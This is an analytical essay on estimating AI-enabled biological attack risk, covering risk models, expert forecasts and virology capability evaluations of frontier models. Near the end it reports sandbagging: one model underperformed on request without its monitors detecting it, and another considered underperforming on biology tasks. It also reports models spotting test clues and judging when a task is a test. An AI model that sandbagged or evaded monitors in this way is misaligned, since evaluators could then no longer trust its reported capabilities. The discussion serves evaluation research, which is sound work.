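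### One accident risk, two answers

A dispute in 2014 and 2015 suggests that the risk of laboratory accidents is hard to estimate, even though they involve no adversary. The dispute was over experiments that made influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals, and how likely they were to start a pandemic by accident.

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that one laboratory doing such research has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. They multiplied the rate of recorded staff infections at American high-containment laboratories, about 0.2% per laboratory per year, by a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would set off widespread transmission.

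Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had done some of the experiments, answered in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He calculated that an infection at his own laboratory in Rotterdam would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. The two estimates differ by a factor of 3 million to 33 million.

Both sides multiplied the chance of an infection by the chance of onward spread, and most of the gap between their estimates comes from the inputs they chose. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed the laboratory was typical of a large class of laboratories and used that class's record. Fouchier started with an infection rate per worker, then reduced it to account for his facility's precautions, which included sealed cabinets, vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and quarantine.

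Three precautions that each cut the risk tenfold cut it a thousandfold together if they fail independently. But if a worker does not notice an exposure, nobody gives the drugs or orders the quarantine, so one lapse defeats two precautions. In 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention believed they had killed a batch of bacteria and sent it, still live, to colleagues in less secure laboratories. Better safety cabinets in the first laboratory would not have protected those colleagues.

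Fouchier's complaint was also reasonable. A well-run laboratory is probably safer than the average one, so some of the difference is real. But a figure of once in 33 billion years requires great confidence that no unlisted kind of accident is possible, and no laboratory's safety record is long enough to support that. Righetti cites the dispute over Fouchier's figures, and a similar one about nuclear terrorism, as evidence that experts can reach vastly different answers even with similar models.

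### Righetti's six parameters

Righetti's own model covers only attacks in which one to five people make a contagious virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. It multiplies six parameters, labelled A, L, O, R, E and D, separately for each of three groups of people. These are Righetti's central estimates for the present, without further help from AI.

| Parameter | Doctorates in laboratory biology | Bachelor's degrees in science or engineering | Everyone else |
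|---|---|---|---|
| A: people who could pay for the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: share able to make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| O: share of those who would also succeed outside one | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R: would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| E: chance that an epidemic follows | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

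A is the most certain of the six, because education statistics give the number of graduates. L is much less certain. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a trained biologist would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most beginners could learn from online courses. L also depends on persistence. Righetti assumes that the number of people still trying halves every time the period doubles, so only about 8% of those who work at the task for a month continue for a year. Forecasters expected most of the successes among bachelor's graduates to come from those who continued for a year. To have a large effect, an AI model would therefore have to speed beginners up enough that they succeeded within three to six months.

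O covers obstacles such as checks on DNA orders and police attention. To estimate it, Righetti compares several loosely related records. Two of 32 known plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War injured the target, whereas 18 of 23 sophisticated robberies succeeded. In a database of terrorist attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, individuals seeking biological ones succeeded about a fifth of the time. Righetti then raises the figure because anyone who has already made a virus is probably more capable than average.

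Righetti's summary tables mislabel O as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The main text defines O as the share who succeed, and the calculation uses it that way. Righetti multiplies the about 33,000 biologists who get past the laboratory stage by 65% to get 22,000 who could complete an attack. If 65% were the share stopped, about 12,000 would remain. Righetti also gives three different figures for bachelor's graduates: 26% in the detailed table, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text.

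Righetti estimates R from past interest in biological weapons and from rarer forms of violence, giving these more weight than a survey whose answers for bachelor's graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 attempts per million people a year. For E, Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that known designs could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks a suitable one, and an 80% chance that it spreads. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds up to 20%. Righetti withholds much of the reasoning because it could help an attacker, so outsiders cannot fully check this estimate.

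D comes from the history of natural epidemics, where the average death toll depends heavily on a few enormous events. Most of the distributions Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to 0.4 million to 1.1 million.

### What happens if AI helps

In Righetti's main scenario, future AI models reach two capability thresholds. The first is laboratory coaching that raises the share of bachelor's graduates who can make a virus from 1% to 11% in a controlled trial. The second is coaching in planning that is good enough for a panel of security experts to rate the graduates' plans satisfactory. The scenario includes only existing safeguards, so that a developer can see what new ones would be worth.

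Righetti raises L to 40% for the biologists, 11% for the bachelor's graduates and 1% for everyone else, and doubles R for the last two groups. The central figure for O stays the same because Righetti assumes that better planning with the planning coach's help roughly offsets the lower ability of the people who now get that far.

In the scenario, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range: 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). The risk grows by a smaller factor than the number of capable people because most of the added people are in groups that Righetti thinks are less inclined to attack. Using the central estimates, biologists account for about three-quarters of the present risk but only about a fifth of the risk in the scenario.

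Ability and willingness also reinforce each other. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success rate of bachelor's graduates rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. An experiment that measures only laboratory skill could therefore miss a large part of the effect.

A second scenario adds an AI model, or some other tool, that helps find new dangerous viruses. The chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3% a year, but expected deaths reach about 52,000 because the epidemics are worse.

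Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records) gave their own figures for the model. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%). This is reassuringly close to Righetti's estimate, but the reviewers had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have pulled their answers towards it. Some reviewers' ranges for the same parameter did not overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger survey whose participants had not seen Righetti's figures.

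### Reading the headline figures

A reader can nearly reproduce the headline figure by hand. Multiplying A, L, O and R in the table gives about 0.59% a year for the biologists, 0.16% for the bachelor's graduates and 0.03% for everyone else. The total is 0.77%, and a fifth of that is 0.15%. The same calculation for the main scenario gives 1.1%, slightly above the published 1.0%.

The close match is partly luck. Righetti gives the median, or middle result, of 100,000 simulated calculations, and the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians. Suppose two unknown quantities are each equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100. Each has a median of 10, but the median of their sum is 101, not 20. Righetti's model adds three groups with very lopsided ranges. In one table, the groups contain 22,000, 100,000 and 49,000 people able to attack. These add up to 171,000, but the stated total is 89,000,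 probably because the three figures are averages and the total is a median.

This matters most for deaths. An epidemic risk of 0.15% multiplied by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 a year, but Righetti's figure is 2,000, again a median, with a range of 146 to 35,000. "Expected deaths" normally means the average over all possibilities, which rare but very bad outcomes pull up. If the simulated results follow the lopsided bell curve that Righetti uses for many of the inputs, their average is roughly four times the median. A policymaker who weighs the cost of a safeguard against expected deaths should therefore use a higher figure than the one in Righetti's summary.

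The $100 billion comparison uses the same medians. In the main scenario, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti multiplies the extra 12,000 deaths by $8.75 million, a standard US government value for preventing one death, which gives about $105 billion a year. The figure leaves out lost output, illness and closed schools. OpenAI's safety framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and Righetti concludes that the scenario qualifies.

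The number of deaths meets that definition, but the comparison is loose. Righetti's 12,000 is a yearly average for an event that would happen about once a century and kill perhaps millions, whereas OpenAI's definition describes the size of a harm. The $100 billion is also a value placed on lives, not economic damage in the ordinary sense.

Righetti suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI models at that level. The risk model leaves out state programmes, larger groups, attacks with agents that do not spread from person to person, and organisms unlike anything that exists. But the true total could still be lower than the result, because the estimate for lone attackers could be too high. If the true value of R were a hundredth of Righetti's guess, the omitted pathways might not add enough risk to bring the total up to the result.

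### When the model itself is wrong

Righetti's ranges reflect doubt about the model's inputs but not the possibility that its structure is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that an estimate of a rare disaster's probability should include the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. Their main example was the claim that a particle accelerator had only a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. If a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but one calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, the chance of a mistake matters far more than the calculated risk.

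In general:

risk = (chance the model is sound × risk according to the model) + (chance it is unsound × risk in that case)

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model behind Righetti's 0.15% estimate is sound, and that the risk is 1% a year if it is not. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.15% + 0.2 × 1%, or 0.32%. More than 60% of this comes from the chance that the model is wrong, so refining the model would achieve little. If better data reduced its estimate tenfold, to 0.015%, the combined estimate would fall only to 0.21%.

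An unsound model can also overstate the risk, but the effect is smaller. If the risk when the model is unsound were 0.01% instead of 1%, the combined figure would be 0.12%. Even a risk of zero in that case could lower the original estimate by no more than a fifth, whereas a high risk could multiply it several times. This imbalance is greater when the model's estimate is smaller, which is why Fouchier's once in 33 billion years is much harder to accept than Righetti's 0.15%.

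The main weakness of the method in practice is that nobody can measure the 80% or the 1%. An analyst could base the 1% on the historical record, since 50 years without a deliberate epidemic gave about that figure under one standard starting assumption. The 80% is a judgement about how often models of this type go wrong. One reason not to set the 80% much higher is that experts built the 2006 DHS assessment at great expense, and it still contained errors in its basic mathematics.

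### Expert panels and simulation

Researchers have recently proposed ways to make the inputs less dependent on one author. Righetti's model, which used outside reviewers and a simulation, is an early example. Anterola and colleagues build on Murray and colleagues' 2025 six-step method, which starts with a defined scenario and ends with an estimate of expected harm. For each type of attack, they calculate the harm with and without AI and take the difference. They then adjust that difference for how the developer releases the model, since a model that anyone can download exposes the public to more misuse than one behind a company's controls.

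For cyberattacks they produce figures, although they describe their inputs as illustrative and want structured expert panels to replace them. For biology they consider the evidence too thin to give a figure, so they use the model to list what is missing. Righetti had much the same shortage of evidence but published a central estimate with a wide range. They disagree about whether readers will take the range seriously or remember only the central estimate of 1%.

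Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, gather stage-by-stage judgements differently. Volunteers write attack plans, with or without an AI model, and panels of technical and operational experts estimate each stage's chance of success. The panels also judge each plan as a whole. Comparing that overall judgement with the product of the stage estimates would help check whether multiplying them gives a reasonable result. But the field is small, so a second panel's opinion is not always independent. Gary Ackerman, a specialist in unconventional weapons, was one of Righetti's reviewers and a co-author of this study.

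Righetti defends rough models on the grounds that they let people see which assumptions they disagree about. Without a model, one expert may call the risk serious and another may call it remote, and neither has to say how many people they think are capable or how many of those would try. The critics of the 2006 assessment do not really contradict this, because they objected to a model so complicated that its users could not see the assumptions. Righetti's model has six parameters, which anyone can change on a public web page.

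Such a model can also show which disagreements research could settle. Trials can narrow the estimate for laboratory skill, but no experiment could measure how many people want to start an epidemic.

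## Asking experts and forecasters

Analysts who cannot measure an input have to ask someone to estimate it. Expert elicitation is the formal way to do this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a research workshop, defines it as a set of methods for drawing out expert judgements and combining them into probabilities with stated uncertainty. Biological risk assessment depends on it more than most fields do. A panel on cyberattacks can check its intuitions against decades of recorded breaches, as Anterola and colleagues point out, but a panel on biological attacks has to reason about events that have not happened. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history.

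### How structured elicitation works

People who give a single best guess tend to be too sure of it, and people in a meeting tend to defer to whoever is most senior. Structured methods are designed to counter both habits. In a Delphi study, participants answer separately and anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the experts also follow a four-step protocol called IDEA. They give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Considering the extremes first makes the experts less likely to settle on a comfortable number.

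Specialists are scarce, so some researchers also ask superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. Others use language models to simulate experts. Participants in the 2026 workshop wanted to test this method, but some worried that nobody had yet validated it.

### A forecast old enough to check

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation, and 85 replied. He asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" in the next five years and in the next ten. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) reported a median answer of 10% for five years and 20% for ten. The averages were 19.7% and 32.6%. Of the 79 people who answered the ten-year question, three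 put the risk below 4% and four put it at 97% or more.

No known attack of that kind happened in either period, but this is only weak evidence against the experts. If the chance of an attack within a decade really was 20%, there was still an 80% chance that none would happen. A sceptic who had said 2% would have put that chance at 98%, so the outcome favours the sceptic by only about 1.2 to 1. It is strong evidence only against the four people who were nearly certain an attack would happen. A five-year estimate of 10% can be valid even if no attack follows, although Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on weapons policy, suggested that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the five-year estimates to be valid.

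Lugar also asked about nuclear, chemical and radiological attacks, and suggested that the answers implied a risk of up to 70% that at least one of the four kinds would happen within ten years. At 70%, a decade with no attack had only a 30% chance, so such a decade is better evidence that the panel was too pessimistic. But the forecast is hard to score because the questionnaire did not define a "major chemical weapons terrorist attack". In 2007 insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine, and the blasts rather than the gas killed most of the victims. Whether those attacks count depends on the definition used.

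Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. Respondents answered once, without a round of discussion, so it was also a weak test of structured elicitation. People kept using the numbers anyway. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a research laboratory that works for the US government, quotes an argument that weighing the costs and benefits of defence is meaningless without an estimate of how likely an attack is. The argument uses Lugar's nuclear figures and adds that the top of the experts' main range, 10% to 50%, would justify five times as much defensive spending as the bottom. It also describes the figures as the risk of an attack on the United States, although Lugar had asked about an attack anywhere in the world.

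### The 2025 forecasts

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, put more precise questions to 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. According to the institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios in which AI models had reached a stated level of ability by early 2026.

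The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or one such epidemic in about 330 years. This estimate rose to 1.5%, or one in 67 years, if an AI model matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Some other scenarios raised the estimate by similar amounts, and the superforecasters' answers were much like the experts'.

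The institute collected the forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME story that Wish Pittsburgh reprinted. Most participants did not expect an AI model to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, when the institute checked with SecureBio. The median forecast was therefore more than five years too late for something that was at most a few months away. The institute thinks AI models have probably also reached a second of its thresholds, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

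This mistake also affects the 0.3% baseline. A baseline forecast should average the risk with the AI capability and the risk without it, weighted by how likely each case is. If the risk is 1.5% with the capability, a baseline of 0.3% implies at most a 20% chance that the capability arrives in time, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. Medians from a group need not add up in this way, but one consistent person's answers must. Anyone who held both views and then learned about o3 should have moved to 1.5%.

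A respondent who imagines an AI model beating virologists in early 2026 will probably also imagine that AI has advanced faster than expected in other ways. The 1.5% estimate reflects all of these assumed advances, so the fivefold increase in estimated risk can't be attributed to the test score alone.

More hopefully, the study's experts expected safeguards to remove most of the risk added by AI. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise a living influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if frontier AI models had to stay proprietary and be protected against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and if the law required DNA and RNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. But the experts were judging safeguards that work roughly as described, so the forecasts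 are not evidence that any particular company's safeguards do.

### Forecasts tested against a laboratory trial

In its next study, the institute could compare forecasts with a real result. Active Site, a non-profit, was running a trial to test whether language models help novices with three core laboratory tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of novices would complete all three. These are the median forecasts.

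| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The other 30 respondents were biosecurity experts, whose median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Overall, respondents expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no statistically significant difference.

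The virologists' forecasts were furthest from both results, mainly because they overestimated how many beginners could do the work without AI. Perhaps people who have done a procedure hundreds of times forget how hard it was to learn. The virologists expected language models to raise the success rate by a third, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double.

With only 17 virologists, the ranking of the groups could be luck. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, neither gap in the forecasts met the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. If the groups did not really differ, a gap as large as the one observed would arise about 6.5% of the time for the language-model forecasts and about 18% of the time for the internet-only forecasts. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the respondents, the three groups stayed in the same order in more than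 75% of the samples, which still leaves the order quite uncertain. There was also only one trial, and because both success rates came out low, whichever group tended to forecast low numbers was bound to look best.

The same respondents forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 resulting in at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. "Human-caused" included laboratory accidents. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial results. Thirty kept their outbreak forecast, 26 lowered it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

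The surprising trial result changed the outbreak forecast only slightly, partly because laboratory skill is only one stage of a threat pathway, and partly because the trial used models from mid-2025 while the forecast was for 2028. The respondents still thought such trials mattered. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without in a repeat of the trial, and 1.3% if half the novices succeeded. But they expected much slower progress, with 7% of the language-model group succeeding in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

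The follow-up also casts some doubt on the 1.5% from the first study. Its respondents made their forecasts after o3 had matched the virologists, so by the first panel's reasoning they should have given a figure well above 0.3%, but they gave 0.3% again. The two panels may have differed, and some respondents may not have heard about o3. Or people may overestimate how much a hypothetical result would change their minds.

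Forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on the written virology test, and they overestimated how much it would help with laboratory work. A policymaker therefore can't correct their forecasts by always adjusting in the same direction.

### Learning or conformity

The outbreak forecasts also fell into a notably narrower range in the second round. Parry and colleagues suggest that the trial results and the other respondents' forecasts built a consensus. But respondents saw both before answering again, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The narrower range would reflect better information if respondents had learned from the trial, but not if they had moved towards the group because they were uncomfortable being far from it.

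Language models had helped less in the trial than most people expected, so the result gave them little reason to raise a forecast. Someone who started at 0.005% and moved up was more likely to be responding to the other forecasts, or to news about AI in the intervening three months. Nine people did raise their forecasts, though they did not necessarily start low. Some of the narrowing might have happened without anyone changing their mind, because 12 of the original respondents did not return, and losing a few people with extreme views would also have narrowed the range.

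Forecasters can reasonably move towards the group's view if other members know things they don't. But the group's agreement is then weaker evidence, since ten people who have copied each other provide little more evidence than one. An experiment could better separate the effect of the trial results from the effect of seeing other forecasts by showing the results to a random half of the respondents and the forecasts to the rest, then comparing how far each half moved.

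### Median or mean

Suppose four experts put the annual risk of a deliberate epidemic at 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. These answers are invented, but the first three match the lower quartile, median and upper quartile in the follow-up study. The median of the four is 0.65%, halfway between the middle two, and the mean is 2.8%. A government would expect an epidemic about every 150 years if it used the median, and about every 35 years if it used the mean.

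Suppose a safeguard would cost $5 billion a year and halve the risk of an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people. At $8.75 million per death prevented, the value Righetti used, the safeguard would be worth about $2.8 billion a year using the experts' median estimate of the risk and $12.4 billion using their mean. The same expert answers therefore put the safeguard's value below its cost or well above it, depending on which average is used.

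The fourth expert's estimate accounts for 88% of the mean. If that person had said 2%, the mean would be 0.8%, and if they had said 30%, it would be 7.8%. The median would stay at 0.65% in both cases. The median therefore protects well against blunders. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, one expert estimating the effect of AI gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having ignored that baseline. Another gave identical answers for easy and hard tasks.

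But the median also discards the fourth expert's warning, which might be right. If a policymaker thinks each of the four experts is equally likely to be correct, the policymaker's own estimate should be the mean. Choosing the median in effect assumes that the fourth expert is mistaken, which is reasonable only if there is some basis for thinking so. A policymaker would naturally want to ask that expert for their reasons, but usually can't when working from a published summary.

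The choice between mean and median has already shaped public reporting. AFP's *Survey Of Weapons Experts Finds Sharp Rise In Chance Of Nuclear Attack* (2005) reported that the experts in Lugar's survey saw a risk "greater than 30 percent" of a major chemical or biological attack in the next decade. That figure was the mean, but half of those who answered the biological question put the risk at 20% or less.

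### A broader panel in 2026

The largest recent elicitation covers AI risks of every kind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, which MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no extra measures. For 18 of the 24, the average answer was at least 10%. Among the five most severe risks, the highest figure was 21.5%, for AI models with dangerous capabilities.

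These percentages are far higher than 0.3% a year, or about 1.5% over five years, but they measure something different. The study counts a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also $100 billion in losses or lasting damage to democracy or privacy. It has no separate estimate for biological weapons, which it groups with cyberattacks and every other kind of weapon, so readers can't derive the probability of a pandemic from that category's score.

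The answers may also be inconsistent with each other. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the combined figure would be lower, but it's not clear that the participants meant to predict anything like that. Participation was selective too. Of the 826 invitations the researchers tracked, 163 led to a completed survey.

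Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that 10% is only a convenient reference level. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, however, argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. That conclusion holds only if 10% is roughly the actual probability, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the figure that way.

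### The dispute over subjective probabilities

Critics of these surveys object that a figure such as 0.3% looks like a measurement but is only the middle of a wide range of opinions. Someone who reads "0.3%" will not guess that a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less. Few people have a feel for the difference between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, so the exact figure may depend on the examples or answer format the researchers used.

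Defenders of numerical estimates reply that verbal ones are worse. In the 1950s Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, found that colleagues who had agreed to call an event a "serious possibility" had meant anything from 20% to 80%. A government that declines to state a probability still has to decide how much to spend, and its budget will imply one. The sensible remedy for false precision is to publish the full range of answers with the reasons for them.

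A wide range of answers helps only if the answers are reasonably independent. Experts in biosecurity read the same papers and attend the same workshops, and many of them entered the field because the threat worried them. If the errors of 77 forecasters were independent, averaging their answers would reduce the typical error by a factor of nearly nine. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be only about 1.4, no better than averaging the answers of two independent people. Most of the experts and superforecasters made the same error on the virology test, expecting the result years later than it came.

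Separate studies can also share people. Righetti thanks the institute, and Bridget Williams in particular, for help with a forecasting survey, and Williams co-wrote the follow-up study. The agreement between the institute's 0.3% and the 0.15% from Righetti's model is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent.

Including different kinds of people on a panel should help. Anterola and colleagues want panels to include specialists in biological weapons and people who work in biodefence, as well as those who study AI and biosecurity. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.01% for human extinction from engineered pathogens, while biorisk experts gave 1%. A panel drawn from only one of those groups would have missed this hundredfold difference. The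 experts also predicted more biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 people than the superforecasters did, but fewer that kill at least 100,000, so they were not more pessimistic on every question.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can score these forecasts, whereas weather forecasters can learn from their errors every week. Even 250 years without the predicted event would favour a forecast of 0.3% a year over one of 1.5% by only about 20 to 1. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists calibration against real outcomes as unresolved, and notes that groups of human experts disagree with each other even before anyone tries to replace them with language models.

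Researchers can instead score people on related questions that resolve soon, and give more weight to those who do well. Parry and colleagues tried a version of this by ranking respondents on 12 questions about the laboratory trial. The top 15 (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts) had put the outbreak risk at 0.18%, against 0.3% for the whole group, and those who answered again lowered it to 0.10%. This difference is small compared with the 200-fold range of opinion. It may mean that the whole group's median was already about right, or that skill at predicting a laboratory trial has little to do with skill at predicting epidemics.

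## Testing what AI models know and can do

Several of the forecasts described above depended on how an AI model would do on a written virology test. Developers and outside evaluators run many such tests before a release because the tests are quick, endanger nobody and give every model the same task. With a question set, they ask a model fixed questions and compare its score with that of human experts. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model freely for dangerous help that a fixed list might miss. For an agent task, evaluators give the model a goal and some software tools, then score what it produces.

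### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is probably the most widely used question set. Virologists who had doctorates or were close to finishing them wrote and checked its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The person or model must pick every true statement and no false ones to earn the mark. The questions concern practical troubleshooting with methods that have both medical and harmful uses, and SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material.

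OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the average score of 36 virology experts as 22.1%. The score is low partly because experts get credit for a question only if they judge every statement in it correctly. If each question had five statements and an expert judged each one independently, a score of 22% would correspond to getting about 74% of statements right, and a score of 56% to about 89%, so a 15-point gap in accuracy would become a 34-point gap in the score.

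The first three scores below come from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public tracker that follows this test because the main developers share it. The other figures come from SecureBio and OpenAI.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
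| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 55.8% (OpenAI), 57.8% (SecureBio) |

OpenAI uses a warning level of 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. o1 passed it in 2024, so passing it no longer distinguishes a new model from one nearly two years old.

The small steps near the bottom of the table are hard to interpret. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3, but that margin appears to cover only the variation between repeated runs. If the 322 questions are treated as a sample of all the troubleshooting problems that virologists meet, the margin is about 5.5 points either way. Two models that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely, but only on those questions. In May 2026 Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* put the latest models at 55% to 61%, although no model SecureBio had tested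 a month earlier scored above 52.0%. The testers may have set the models up differently.

### Red teams and agents

Three SecureBio specialists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with two early versions of GPT-5.5. In one exchange, they gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed experiments that largely matched a real but not yet published follow-up study. A multiple-choice test could not have revealed this ability. The result is less impressive if the next experiments were obvious to anyone in the field, which is hard for an outsider to judge.

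A red team's findings also depend on who takes part. Two of the three specialists struggled to tell how much the model knew because it refused so often in their research fields.

Anthropic had its own specialists and others from the consultancy Deloitte test Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026, and score the model's help on a standard rubric. Two biology experts rated it as equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist, and several reviewers praised design help that "few people could provide on demand". The red-teamers also judged most of the catastrophic scenarios they had developed with the model to be feasible. But they were judging their own work, and nobody can safely test those judgments in a laboratory.

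Agent tasks produce more concrete results to score. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tasks such as writing code for a laboratory robot, running a protein-design workflow and rebuilding a published biological AI model from its scientific paper. The worry behind these tasks is that an agent could operate specialist tools its user could not. GPT-6 Astra was the first model in SecureBio's tests to design plausible proteins within the limits on time and computing power.

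An answer that gets a perfect score may still be impractical. SecureBio also tests whether agents can get past the screening of DNA orders, using versions of the models that lack the usual trained refusals. One of Astra's answers received full marks, but SecureBio's experts had doubts about its efficiency and reliability and left open whether it would work in practice. Agents can also fail for reasons unrelated to biology. GPT-5.5, for example, reasoned well about the science but sometimes submitted a script with the wrong indentation.

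### Why one model can have several scores

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so evaluators have to decide how to score refusals. OpenAI publishes both the plain score and the score that would result if every refusal counted as correct, including for its four tests of Astra's practical laboratory knowledge.

| Test | Expert level | Plain score | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
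| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, whether Astra scores above or below the experts depends on how refusals are scored. The gap between its two scores corresponds to refusals on 16 of the 60 questions. SecureBio usually leaves refused questions out, which would give a score of about 86% here. This assumes the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, but those are likely to be the most sensitive ones and may not be typical.

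It is not always clear what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a protein-design task but offered a safer alternative that supplied much of what the original task required. On one task, it said in every run that it was refusing, yet it still earned marks.

The choice of tasks also affects scores. In SecureBio's June report, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered an average of 82% of the performance of the published biological models it rebuilt. In the September comparison, Sol averaged 69% and Astra 83%. Astra looks no better than Sol if its score is compared with Sol's June result, but much better if compared with Sol's September result. The September comparison is the better guide because both models attempted the same six tasks.

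A test may also contain clues that no real user would provide. In one test that OpenAI has retired, the model had to identify which of five candidate molecules would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some intermediate versions of the model inferred from a label in the test software that exactly one would. A model that knows this can guess correctly 20% of the time, and OpenAI's warning level was only 30%.

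A model that notices a clue in a task may also notice that the task is a test. xAI reports that its Grok 4.6 model reasons about a task's contents and the testing environment to judge intent before it proceeds or refuses. This is sensible in a deployed model, but evaluators then have to ask whether it would treat a real user's files the same way as staged ones.

A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that Astra held back in the biology tests. Anthropic saw milder signs of the problem in a version of Mythos 5 from which it had removed the safety training. That version still tended to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic did not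 think this significantly affected its conclusions.

Poor prompting, missing tools and hidden underperformance all lower a model's test scores, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what the model could do. A high score on a sound test is therefore more informative than a low one.

### From a score to a risk

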